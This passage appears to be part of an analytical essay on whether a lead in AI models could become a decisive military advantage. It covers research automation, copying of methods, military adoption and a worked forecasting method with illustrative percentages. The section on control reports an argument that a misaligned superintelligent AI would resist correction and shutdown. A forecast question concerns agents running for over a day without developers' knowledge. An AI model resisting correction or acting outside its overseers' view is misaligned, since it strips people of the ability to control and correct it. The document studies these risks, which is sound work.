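*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found weaker results on a harder question. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 follow-up experiments. Another agent attempted all of them, including those the models had ranked last. AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those as both non-obvious and a step beyond the original paper. The models' top choices were better than random picks, but not measurably better than the first experiment each model had written down.

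Companies' own assurances are a poor guide to how far AI research has been automated. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the argument did not support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey and partly because research could speed up substantially earlier than it assumed. Amodei, Anthropic's head, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. Research has begun to speed up, though by less than that suggests, because writing code is only part of the work.

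Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a country might do with such a lead. It might gain an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's infrastructure. It might also gain a "strategic monopoly", which would require a way to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles or to shoot down whatever the rival launched. They think superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could speed up all military research at once. Schmidt and Wang had both run companies or commissions that gained from larger military AI budgets, but their paper also warns against attempting a monopoly, and that warning would not help justify spending on one.

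A lead becomes decisive only if it lasts long enough for the leader to turn it into an advantage the rival cannot counter. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but it had built few of them, and the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

### Copying, slow adoption and control

Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead will not last because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept the methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Racing ahead may therefore help the follower. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies do not leak. Stealth aircraft designs and the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed out of rivals' reach for decades, because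 building the aircraft and the machines takes special factories and unwritten know-how.

This reply is weaker for the case that matters most, an AI that is rapidly improving itself, because the company might keep it private and competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use. A follower would then have to steal the weights or repeat the research, and would also need enough chips to run the resulting model. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improvement would compound, because large increases in compute bring small gains and hardware and electricity set limits. The recent doubling time on *TasteVal* is evidence against an early slowdown, though it cannot show how long the trend will continue.

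Slow adoption is a separate obstacle. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to change armies. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI agents' poor work, and their job became designing the conditions the agents worked in. If three specialists had to adjust that much, an army will have to adjust far more.

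Ding's history is a good guide to factories and armies but a less certain one to software. The Firefox team used Mythos within weeks. A cyberattack needs no new aircraft or production line, so a model lead is likely to have its first military effects in cyberattacks. Ding only briefly mentions that AI could speed up its own spread, and his evidence comes from technologies that could not.

The most serious doubt is whether the leader would control the system it had built, since a government that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from its lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, and that shutting it down might be impossible. They also describe two more familiar risks of a race, that a rival might overtake the leader or start a war to avoid falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage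 any project that came close to a monopoly, while others doubt that cyberattacks could do enough damage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) notices an inconsistency in Amodei's argument. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses a Chinese lead he assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. He does acknowledge that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies try to prevent.

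### From a six-month lead to a military advantage

A forecaster can test the decisive-advantage claim by breaking it into steps. The forecaster first states the outcome and a date. For example, if one country's best models lead by six months on 1 January 2028, will that country have, by the end of 2030, a military advantage that its rival cannot offset? The forecaster then lists everything that has to happen between the lead and the advantage. The percentages here are invented to show the method, and each is conditional on the steps above it happening.

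| Link | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research so much that the lead becomes worth years of ordinary progress | 40% |
| The rival does not close the gap by copying or theft before the leader can use it | 50% |
| The leader's armed forces put the new abilities into service in that time | 20% |
| The rival's countermeasures, including nuclear weapons, fail to cancel the advantage | 25% |
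| The leader keeps control of its own systems | 80% |
| All five | 0.8% |

The result is about one in 125. The forecaster should then look for other ways to reach the same outcome. A country with slightly older models and many more drone factories might gain the advantage instead. As Bauschard points out, drones also require minerals, engineers and supply chains, and no benchmark measures those.

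The disputed estimates deserve the most work. Ding would put the third link well below 20 per cent, and Anthropic far above it. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that even superintelligence would struggle against some countermeasures, which is relevant to the fourth link. Changing one link at a time shows how much each dispute affects the forecast.

| Change | Chance of the outcome |
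|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Armed forces adopt new models within weeks (20% becomes 80%) | 3.2% |
| The rival steals the model's weights (50% becomes 5%) | 0.08% |
| Research gains soon fade (40% becomes 10%) | 0.2% |
| Countermeasures nearly always work (25% becomes 5%) | 0.16% |

Raising the third link to 100 per cent would multiply the result by five, while raising the last to 100 per cent would increase it by only a quarter. Forecasters therefore gain more from studying how quickly armed forces adopt AI than from working out whether the model lead is six months or seven. The links also affect one another. If AI does compress years of research into months, it may help to design weapons and defeat countermeasures too. Raising the third link to 60 per cent and the fourth to 50 per cent gives 4.8 per cent, six times the original figure. People who disagree about the speed of AI research will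 therefore often disagree about the later links.

Even a 0.8 per cent chance of a rival gaining a decisive advantage matters, because the loss could be enormous, but the calculation must also include the risks that racing creates. Suppose that racing raises the chance of a disastrous loss of control from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. If a government considers the two outcomes equally bad, that extra percentage point outweighs the entire 0.8 per cent risk that racing might prevent. If the chance of a rival's decisive advantage is instead 4.8 per cent, racing could be worthwhile, provided that it removed more than about a fifth of that risk.

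Forecasts should also account for how much safety measures would reduce a lead, which varies greatly with the measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules now under discussion would reduce it by 1 or 2 per cent, to about 9.8 to one. A pause uses up the lead directly. At the end of November 2026, Amodei asked Congress for new rules, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if they stopped all progress and China did not wait too, though in practice other research would continue. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

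Finally, the forecaster replaces "who is ahead?" with questions that have dates, and decides beforehand how each answer would change the estimate. The questions below could go with the five links. Their percentages are illustrative too.

| Link | Question | Link if yes | Link if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up | By 31 October 2027, will the best model be at least 8 times as efficient on *TasteVal*'s tasks as the best of October 2026? | 60% | 25% |
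| Copying fails | On 31 December 2027, will the best Chinese model be at least six months behind on the US government's secret tests? | 60% | 30% |
| Armed forces adopt quickly | By 31 December 2028, will either country have put a new frontier model into combat systems within 90 days of its release? | 40% | 15% |
| Countermeasures fail | By 31 December 2028, will a nuclear power say that it can no longer hide its submarines or mobile missiles? | 50% | 20% |
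| The leader keeps control | By 31 December 2027, will a developer report agents that ran for more than a day without its staff knowing? | 60% | 85% |

If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, it will rise 16-fold in a year, so the answer to the first question could still be "yes" if growth slowed somewhat. A "yes" would raise the overall estimate from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, and a "no" would lower it to 0.5 per cent.

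The forecasts that would follow a "yes" and a "no", weighted by how likely each answer is, must also average to today's forecast. For the first link, a forecast of 40 per cent that would rise to 60 after a "yes" and fall to 25 after a "no" implies a 43 per cent chance of a "yes". A forecaster who thinks a "yes" is much more likely than that should raise the 40 per cent now instead of waiting until October.

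The question about combat systems is the hardest to answer because armed forces keep that information secret. Forecasters should not take a lack of public evidence as a "no", or assume the worst, as the missile analysts did. Budgets, contracts and exercises are partly public, and forecasters can state in advance which of them would count as evidence.
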